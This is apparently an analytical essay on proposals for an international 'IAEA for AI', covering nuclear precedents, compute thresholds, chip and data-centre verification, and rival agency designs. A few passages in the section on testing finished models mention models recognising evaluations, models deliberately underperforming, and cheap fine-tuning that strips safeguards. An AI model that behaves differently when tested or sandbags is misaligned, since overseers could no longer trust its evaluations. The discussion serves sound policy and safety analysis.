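But the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to inspections mainly of other countries. Together they had about 40,000 warheads in 1968 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. An AI agency would have to start with American and Chinese companies, because they build the most capable models. Inspecting them would be much closer to what Stalin rejected in 1946 than to what his successors accepted. The history also raises doubts about the worldwide halt that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, since the NPT did not stop the leading powers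 from building more bombs.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, has a better example of rivals restraining themselves. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the two superpowers agreed limits on their long-range missiles. SALT shows that bitter enemies can make such agreements, but each side checked the other with its own satellites and intelligence, without an international agency. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection had held up earlier arms control agreements.

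### Do governments agree about the danger?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Their objections include the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of any consensus on risk like the one that followed Hiroshima.

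Hatz still defends the comparison, because scholars use it in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They use it to find concepts for analysing rivalry, to learn from approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but the fact that diplomats once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium does not make a similar plan for AI any more likely to succeed.

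The most serious political objection is the lack of consensus on risk. After August 1945, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that its accident risks can seem subtle, dependent on theory or far-fetched. A government that regards losing control of AI as science fiction is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to prevent it. Governments may also worry about different things. One that mainly fears engineered pathogens would want a very different agency from one that mainly fears falling behind economically.

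The contrast with 1945 is weaker than it appears, though, because governments knew what the bomb could do and the Baruch Plan still failed within a year. Agreeing that a technology is powerful can make governments want it more. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear either the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and many American officials valued the bomb as a source of diplomatic leverage.

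This is a problem for Belfield's reply to the objection. He sees a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the key states that frontier AI could seriously threaten national security. He accepts that scientists have not reached a consensus, particularly about future models, but expects testing to help. Government institutes can measure how much a model would assist someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Such tests can probably bring governments closer to agreement on misuse, but they can do less to settle whether people will lose control of systems that nobody has built yet. Concern for national security also started a nuclear arms race two decades before it led to the NPT.

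Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, are more cautious than Belfield. They think the major powers could share an interest in safety, but expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a multilateral agreement unlikely until the powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

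Such a balance may be harder to find with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, further weapons add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so a government may never feel that it has enough.

### Companies, profits and the missing bargain

Governments controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, when its commercial value was still unknown. Private companies, by contrast, lead in AI, which businesses around the world already use.

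Private ownership itself is probably a small obstacle. IAEA inspectors routinely visit company-owned power stations, because the state that signed the safeguards agreement must give them access. Belfield thinks that international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on the five to ten biggest developers. The money at stake is a larger problem. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because it was worried about its trade secrets. AI developers also have secrets to protect, and their governments want them to stay ahead.

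The NPT also had a clear dividing line. A country counted as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No comparable line exists in AI, where a leading model can become ordinary within a couple of years. Countries behind the AI frontier would also have to give up more than non-nuclear states did. The NPT required those states to forgo a weapon that most of them did not want, but left them free to build nuclear power stations. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the same general-purpose models that countries behind the frontier hope to use in industry, medicine and research.

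The leading countries would therefore have to offer a lot in return. Belfield's agency would promote access to AI and share its benefits, and only countries that met its standards could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. He concedes that critics may find this as unfair as the NPT, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. He also thinks the most likely founders are American allies, without China. Such an agency might be useful, but one of the two rivals would not have agreed to it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Soviet refusal in 1946 that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would have good reason to see Belfield's agency as such a plan.

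Relations between the great powers may favour an AI agency more than they favoured a nuclear one in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and were less locked into a zero-sum contest. But that was before October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

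### Could an AI agency start small?

Belfield expects governments to build an agency in stages. National institutes would first test models and compare methods. Their shared practices would gradually become international standards, and inspections of data centres would come last. He bases this on the IAEA's slow growth from narrow early safeguards.

Nuclear history supports his account of how such institutions develop. Few governments in 1957 would have agreed to the inspections of the 1970s, let alone those of the Additional Protocol, but by the time these were introduced the agency had trained staff, established procedures and many members. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay by Signore Galilei, draws a similar conclusion from that plan's failure, arguing that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a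 dangerous technology.

In the meantime, the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. By the time the NPT opened for signature, five countries had tested a bomb. The world survived this partly because each new nuclear power needed years of national effort to build a bomb, and partly, perhaps, through luck.

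AI is developing faster than governments built nuclear oversight. Belfield estimated in 2024 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 10,000 times as much compute as its 2019 model GPT-2, and that developers could manage another 10,000-fold increase by 2030. If governments moved at the nuclear pace, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, they would found an AI agency in 2034 and agree on comprehensive inspections in 2048. To keep up with AI, they would have to move several times faster. The IAEA's powers grew most after shocks. The NPT followed China's first nuclear test by four years, and the Additional Protocol came after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons program.

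## What would inspectors of AI inspect?

IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, count fuel assemblies and measure isotopes. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a store is no longer there. A trained AI model is a file made up mostly of numbers called weights, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

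Inspectors would also find it hard to establish what a model can do. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the nuclear comparison fails here, because testers can show that a model has a particular ability but cannot prove that it doesn't. Unless an "IAEA for AI" solved this problem, in Rost's view, it would copy the IAEA without the measurements that make it work.

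The usual reply is that making a frontier model takes a lot of equipment, which is much harder to hide than the model file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for concentrating on compute. Large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to notice, governments can restrict sales of the best chips, and the computing operations can be counted. Tracking electricity or algorithms instead would work less well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses and that stored algorithms take up very little space.

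Very few companies can make the equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

This is a good reply, but inspectors of chips would measure how much computing went into a model, and only indirectly how dangerous it is. Scher and Thiergart (2025) accept this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would prefer rules that restricted dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's safety case. They use training compute as a proxy because AI safety is still too poorly understood for anyone to write such rules.

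### How big is a frontier training run?

The threshold in the Californian law, for example, is 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers still use as a yardstick, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that rate.

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

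A developer could therefore finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts (MW), so this run would draw about 29 MW and use about 70 gigawatt-hours in total. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. This run would use almost 200 times as much per day.

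The same run would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips and about eight years with 1,000. A small site is easier to hide, but it would be too slow to be of much use for a run at this threshold.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses:

1. The developer really did the training, or other computing, that it declared.
2. What it declared complies with the rules.
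3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No one has hidden data centres or large collections of chips.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these, and would presumably choose the weakest.

### Chips

Most proposals include a register of advanced chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identifier, and owners would declare its location and report any sale or move. Chips suit this kind of accounting well because inspectors can count them, as they do nuclear fuel assemblies, whereas plutonium in solution has to be measured.

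Inspectors would begin counting chips at the factories that make them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could estimate the most chips a plant could produce from its floor area and number of lithography machines, then compare this with its declared output. Governments could also look for unexplained surges in customs records and for large, unusual payments.

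Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new chips reliably today, because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of the size calculated above, although nobody has shown that any one owner has that many chips.

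Someone also has to check that registered chips stay where they should be. The United States already faces this problem because it restricts exports of advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could introduce within about a year. It rates checks of shipping documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge them. It rates visits as highly effective but invasive, and expensive enough to reserve for risky cases. The agency could also ask an owner to send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice.

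An inspection can fail if inspectors trust what they are shown. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The group allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of machines that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works and check who is showing them round.

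The cheapest method rated as highly effective relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This can show that a chip has not gone to another continent, but it cannot identify the building. It also doesn't work while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse.

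All of this costs money. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027, roughly as much as the IAEA's entire regular budget, and Avellar and Grunewald still think the bureau would be short of resources. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At perhaps $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than a fifth of what the example run needs.

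### Data centres

Operators would declare the location, power use and hardware of their large data centres. Governments can check much of this without permission, using satellite images and other intelligence. Epoch AI has done so using only public sources, starting with permits and company documents and confirming the details in satellite images. So far it has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's frontier chips, but it looked only for large sites.

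Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into 2,000 square metres and still need a row of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten show that this clue disappears as sites get smaller. The last column applies the earlier calculation to each size.

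| H100-equivalent chips | Power | What analysts could see from above | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | About 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units common on other commercial buildings | About 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | About 79 years |

The limit of 10 MW comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government that worked hard at it could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

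Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is few enough to check one by one. They estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses also draw about 0.1 MW.

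Once inspectors know about a site, Wasil and colleagues would have them visit it to compare serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering, read the chips' activity logs and check the building's security. They cite precedents for several kinds of visit. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year. An earlier treaty let inspectors stay permanently at certain facilities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when another country is suspicious.

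A visitor can establish that 29,000 chips are in a building and switched on. Finding out what they are computing is much harder.

### Training runs

Nobody independently checks what developers report. Ansari finds that the European Union's AI Act, the American reporting rules of 2023 (which President Trump revoked in 2025) and the British voluntary scheme have all relied on the developers' own compute figures.

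As a rough check on a developer's declaration, inspectors could use a data centre's metered electricity use to estimate how many operations it performed. But a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. In one set of experiments, software that also used data on network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training 95% of the time, across ten types of model, though the users were not trying to deceive it.

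Designers could also build the meter into the chip. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers added them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. A stronger design gives each chip an allowance that falls as it works. When that runs out, the chip needs a new licence. The design would spread 10,000 small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip, using less than 1% of an H100's area in total. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough of the world's chips had the feature.

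In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with software that detected and restricted mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues treat these cards as the closest precedent for chips that automatically report forbidden uses. Miners found ways round the restriction within about a year, and a government trying to evade similar controls would have much greater resources.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see more promise in separate devices, because both sides can take these apart and examine them. One of their schemes would work roughly as follows:

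1. Devices on the network cables inside a data centre compute a short code from all the data that passes. Nobody can work back from the code to the data, and any change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The developer gives the codes to the inspectors but keeps the data.
3. Later, the developer loads the data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there recompute the codes, which confirms that this is the original data.
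4. The neutral data centre tests the data against the agreed rules and releases only the result.

The inspectors would learn whether the developer had complied without seeing the model. Researchers are already working on parts of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines the link between a data centre and the outside world. A single checkpoint there could cover a whole cluster, so inspectors would not have to monitor every chip.

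Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years with a serious effort. They think some of the separate devices might take only months to build and install. That sounds optimistic, especially as they also say that the cost, difficulty and timing of the network scheme at full scale are still unknown. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both built-in and separate devices until much more research is done. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

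### The finished model

Even if inspectors knew exactly which model a company had trained, with what data and how much compute, they would still have to judge whether the model was dangerous.

Developers already publish test results for new models, and inspectors could repeat the tests or run their own. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, using chips designed to keep each party's data secret from the others. Baker and colleagues think determined hackers could probably defeat the current versions of this technology, but the pilot shows that outsiders can test a model without the company handing it over.

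A test can miss an ability because the testers asked the wrong question, or because the model behaved differently during the test. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. The model people use may also differ from the one inspectors approved. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

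Rost's more basic objection is that checking a model's capabilities, unlike counting centrifuges, requires an inspector as capable as the model. This is not always true. A tester can confirm that a program runs, or that a model has broken into a practice network, without being able to write the program or break into the network themselves. The objection is much more convincing when success is hard to recognise, for instance if a model has produced a novel biological design that only a few specialists could assess, or is deliberately performing badly. These cases also matter most to an agency concerned with catastrophe.

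Inspectors could use AI themselves. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), Brundage hopes that as models become more dangerous, equally capable "AI auditors" will help check them. The two sides would then have to agree on an auditor that neither could secretly influence, which Harack and colleagues treat as an open problem.

Brundage also worries about speed. Nuclear specialists use "breakout" to mean the time a state needs to get the material for a bomb after deciding to build one, usually weeks or months. Brundage thinks the decisive step with AI could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If he is right, an annual verdict on each country, like the IAEA's, would be of little use, and inspectors would need to monitor continuously.

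### Staff and documents

A frontier model takes many people to build, and some of them will know if their employer is breaking the rules. Inspectors could interview staff, read training records and internal safety documents, and look for inconsistencies. Governments could also protect and pay people who come forward.

Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

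Governments could start relying on human sources sooner than any other method, because it needs no new technology. Nuclear history also supports this method, since an opposition group exposed Iran's secret sites before inspectors did. But staff on a secret government project might be few, loyal and closely watched, and they could risk prison for treason if they spoke out, unlike a bank employee in New York who goes to a regulator. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on human sources alone, and Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of such sources is unclear. Intelligence agencies could look for the same information covertly, but they would find it hard to convince other countries of what they had found without revealing how they found it.

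### Which IAEA tools would work for AI?

In a 2026 study, Krawec listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a country's nuclear programme, setting aside whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI". The tools belong to three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news and trade data. For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in model development and in compute, then considered how hard the counterpart would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take.

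Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and AI has no equivalent of the swipe samples that can reveal secret enrichment. The tools that transfer best to AI deal with information, and Krawec examines three of them.

The IAEA's database of public sources would need the least change to work for AI. Independent researchers could build an AI version from model announcements, patents, research papers and shipping records without anyone's permission. Krawec rates this as highly feasible and proposes making the database public.

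Voluntary reporting would need to be adapted for AI. Countries can send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, and more often. AI companies already publish reports on their new models, and could add summaries of compute use, records of misuse and the results of attempts to break the models' safeguards. Krawec gives this a medium rating because it depends on the companies' goodwill, though the threat of legislation might encourage them to report.

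The compulsory inventory would fail for now. Nuclear plants must list all their material, and a data centre could list its chips, memory and networking equipment just as easily. But Krawec gives this a low rating because no international body has the power to demand the list.

The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would help inspectors spot large construction projects, but it would rarely expose a company or government that withheld information. Inspectors would learn far more from the inventory, but the obstacle to it is political. Krawec suggests setting up an international research programme on verification inside an existing organisation and using the three streams of information to check one another.

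### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

The discussion so far assumes that a dangerous model needs about 10^26 operations. That figure will soon fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

Gomes cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

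Those price falls show how quickly the economics can change, but not how fast training requirements are falling, because they are for using models and partly reflect cheaper chips. The table below starts from the 29,000 chips in the earlier example. It shows how many chips a developer would need to train an equally capable model, again in 100 days, if the training compute required fell threefold a year or, at the extreme, ninefold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's price falls.

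| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Ninefold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| 1 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 40 |

Even at the slower rate, the site would shrink within a year to about the smallest size that analysts can reliably find from space. The run would also use only a third of 10^26 operations, so the developer would not have to declare it.

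Regulators also face pressure to raise their thresholds. The biggest developers keep increasing their spending, and Ansari reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. More and more routine models therefore exceed any fixed threshold, and some researchers want the European Union to raise its own from 10^25 to 10^26. An agency would have to raise its threshold to avoid inspecting too many ordinary products, but lower it to keep covering the same dangers.

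Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel would lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They note that the European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote in the European Parliament. Lowering the threshold would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would already monitor any cluster with the power of 16 H100s, which is two ordinary AI servers.

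Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They think inspectors should watch the frontier so that governments understand each new capability and can prepare defences before it spreads. This aim is more realistic, and more modest than the IAEA's. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, does not shrink every year, as the resources needed for a given AI capability do.

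### Secrets and sovereignty

A company's model weights and training methods may be worth billions, and a government may regard them as military assets. Inspectors who could examine them closely enough to verify compliance with a treaty could also steal them. For this reason, many of the proposals rely on sealed devices and neutral data centres, and Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment.

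Lists of data centres are less sensitive, though an enemy could use them to choose targets, as Iran fears with its nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But by then both countries could retaliate after an attack, which may have made the information less dangerous to share.

Building monitoring into chips raises a problem of trust. American companies design most of the leading chips, and a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that a monitoring feature could also be used to spy on China or switch off its data centres. Ruling this out would be very hard, because examining the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it. Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this problem, because factories can make them with older, simpler technology that both sides can check. Ansari argues that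 the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

Most inspections would take place in two countries. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. Other countries would have little for inspectors to visit, but could still lose out if an agency restricted the chips and models they import.

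### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and many of the smaller ones run on a home computer. No inspector could track all the copies, and a developer that later discovered a serious danger could not recall them.

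Gomes nevertheless opposes simply restricting these open-weight models. For countries without advanced chips, they are one of the few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign cloud company. Gomes argues that if governments cut off access without offering an alternative, people would turn to smuggled chips, unregulated providers and unapproved tools, where oversight is weaker. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling cases are relevant, but the survey provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, because secretly using a public chatbot at work is very different from using AI to make a pathogen.

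Gomes would build the controls into chips, which would limit the computing available to any program without proof of compliance. An international body like the IAEA would oversee the system. This might eventually restrain large-scale misuse in data centres, but it would not affect the millions of chips already sold, and governments would have to monitor personal computers to stop small-scale use.

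Inspectors would therefore have to inspect the most capable open-weight models before publication. A developer still needs a large cluster to train such a model, and inspectors could find the cluster, check the training run and test the model while the developer held the only copies.

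## What would the proposed agencies do, and how do they differ?

Inspection is only one of the jobs that people have in mind for an international AI agency, and some proposals that cite the IAEA leave it out. In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature in *International AI Institutions* and sorted the proposed bodies into seven models by their main purpose:

- building scientific consensus
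- building political consensus and norms
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- doing joint research
- sharing benefits and access

In the same year, Ho and colleagues identified eight tasks for international institutions and grouped them into four possible bodies.

| Body | Job | Existing examples | Main difficulty |
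|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on about benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to assess, and pressure from politicians |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA | Keeping up with the technology and persuading countries to join |
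| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | The same models can have dangerous uses |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent for the second body, and the IAEA's reserve bank of nuclear fuel as a precedent for the third. Two people who want an "IAEA for AI" may therefore want different agencies.

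Ho and colleagues also match each task to the problems it could help with. Common standards could make AI development safer and spare companies from conflicting national rules. For managing rivalry between states, they list monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, but not standards. Several later proposals are presented as ways to restrain an AI race but offer little more than standards.

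### Trade as leverage

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, but governments apply them to their own airlines. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization on similar lines. It would certify countries instead of companies:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
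2. Each country's own regulator applies them to the companies there.
3. The organisation checks whether each country meets the standards, and certifies those that do.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. After a transition period, a country has to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

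Governments usually have to cooperate to punish a cheat, and each is tempted to leave the burden to others. The last rule is the cleverest part of the design because it reverses this problem. Any country that kept trading with a cheat would risk its own access to the market, so governments would have to cooperate to let the cheat off.

The organisation's board would include countries with and without frontier developers, technical experts, and civil society groups. International inspectors would not normally enter the leading laboratories, which should reassure governments worried about losing secrets. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit, or a small group of them could start and admit others later.

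The plan covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They expect arms control to take longer and see civilian rules as a testing ground for it. In the meantime, a government could move its most dangerous project into the defence ministry without losing its certificate.

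Customs officers enforcing the import ban would also struggle to find goods with no AI in their supply chains, because AI now helps write so much ordinary software. And the ban would hurt a small exporting country far more than the United States, since few governments would stop importing American goods because an international organisation had refused to certify the country.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency as one of four linked institutions. All four get their leverage from chips, which are easier to identify than AI inside other products.

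The first is national regulation. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later need its approval. They would have to protect their models from theft, report how they used large data centres, and let outsiders test models before release. A company that refused could not accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run.

The International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would deny advanced chips to countries that the agency had not certified. Belfield points out that each item nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Chip suppliers could therefore apply an agreed ban more easily than nuclear suppliers.

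The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at highly secure sites. It would start with a pilot, gradually absorb competing projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single government. He also wants better security than companies had in 2024, when none met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable foreign intelligence services.

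The joint project would make the agency harder to trust, because the same governments would build the most powerful models, control the chips and lead the body that judged everyone else. China has also been under American chip restrictions since 2022, so the threat of losing access gives it little reason to join. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

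### An agency that licenses nobody

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed a stricter agency, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would help states enforce global red lines. He returned to the idea in July 2026 with the British computer scientist Wendy Hall. Both had been involved in the UN's advisory body on AI.

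*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) describes an agency that would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common methods for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. An existing network of national AI institutes could do much of the technical work.

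Under the proposal, a coalition could start work before every country joins and gain legitimacy over time. The suggested leaders are Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but neither should be able to delay the start.

This is probably the easiest of the scholarly designs to set up, because members would give up little, but it is also the weakest. Chesterman and Hall complain that leading AI companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, and argue that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority. But they don't explain what their agency would do if a company refused to hand over its test results. The coalition would have some leverage, since South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

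Chesterman and Hall think the main conflict is between governments and private companies, and that people exaggerate the one between East and West. Their view is reasonable for evidence and incident reports, which are useful even if a rival country contributes nothing. It is less convincing for limits on development, because neither the US nor China wants to restrain its own companies if the other country does not do the same.

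### An agreement to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from that rivalry and go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can build it safely. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

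The 2025 draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Developers could no longer train models on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models.

Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the 40% of full speed assumed earlier for large clusters, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. The time they would need to reach the banned level is

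10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

But they could reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so the owner of such a small cluster could break the reporting rule without anyone noticing.

Efficiency gains could make these limits useless, so the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists work, and station auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea, and want exceptions for work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis.

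An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that would run the monitoring. The technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval.

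Under the 2025 draft, approving an inspection requires consensus, so China or the United States could block any inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto either. In the draft, the two powers would make up for the veto by running their own checks, using their intelligence agencies and all the technical body's data.

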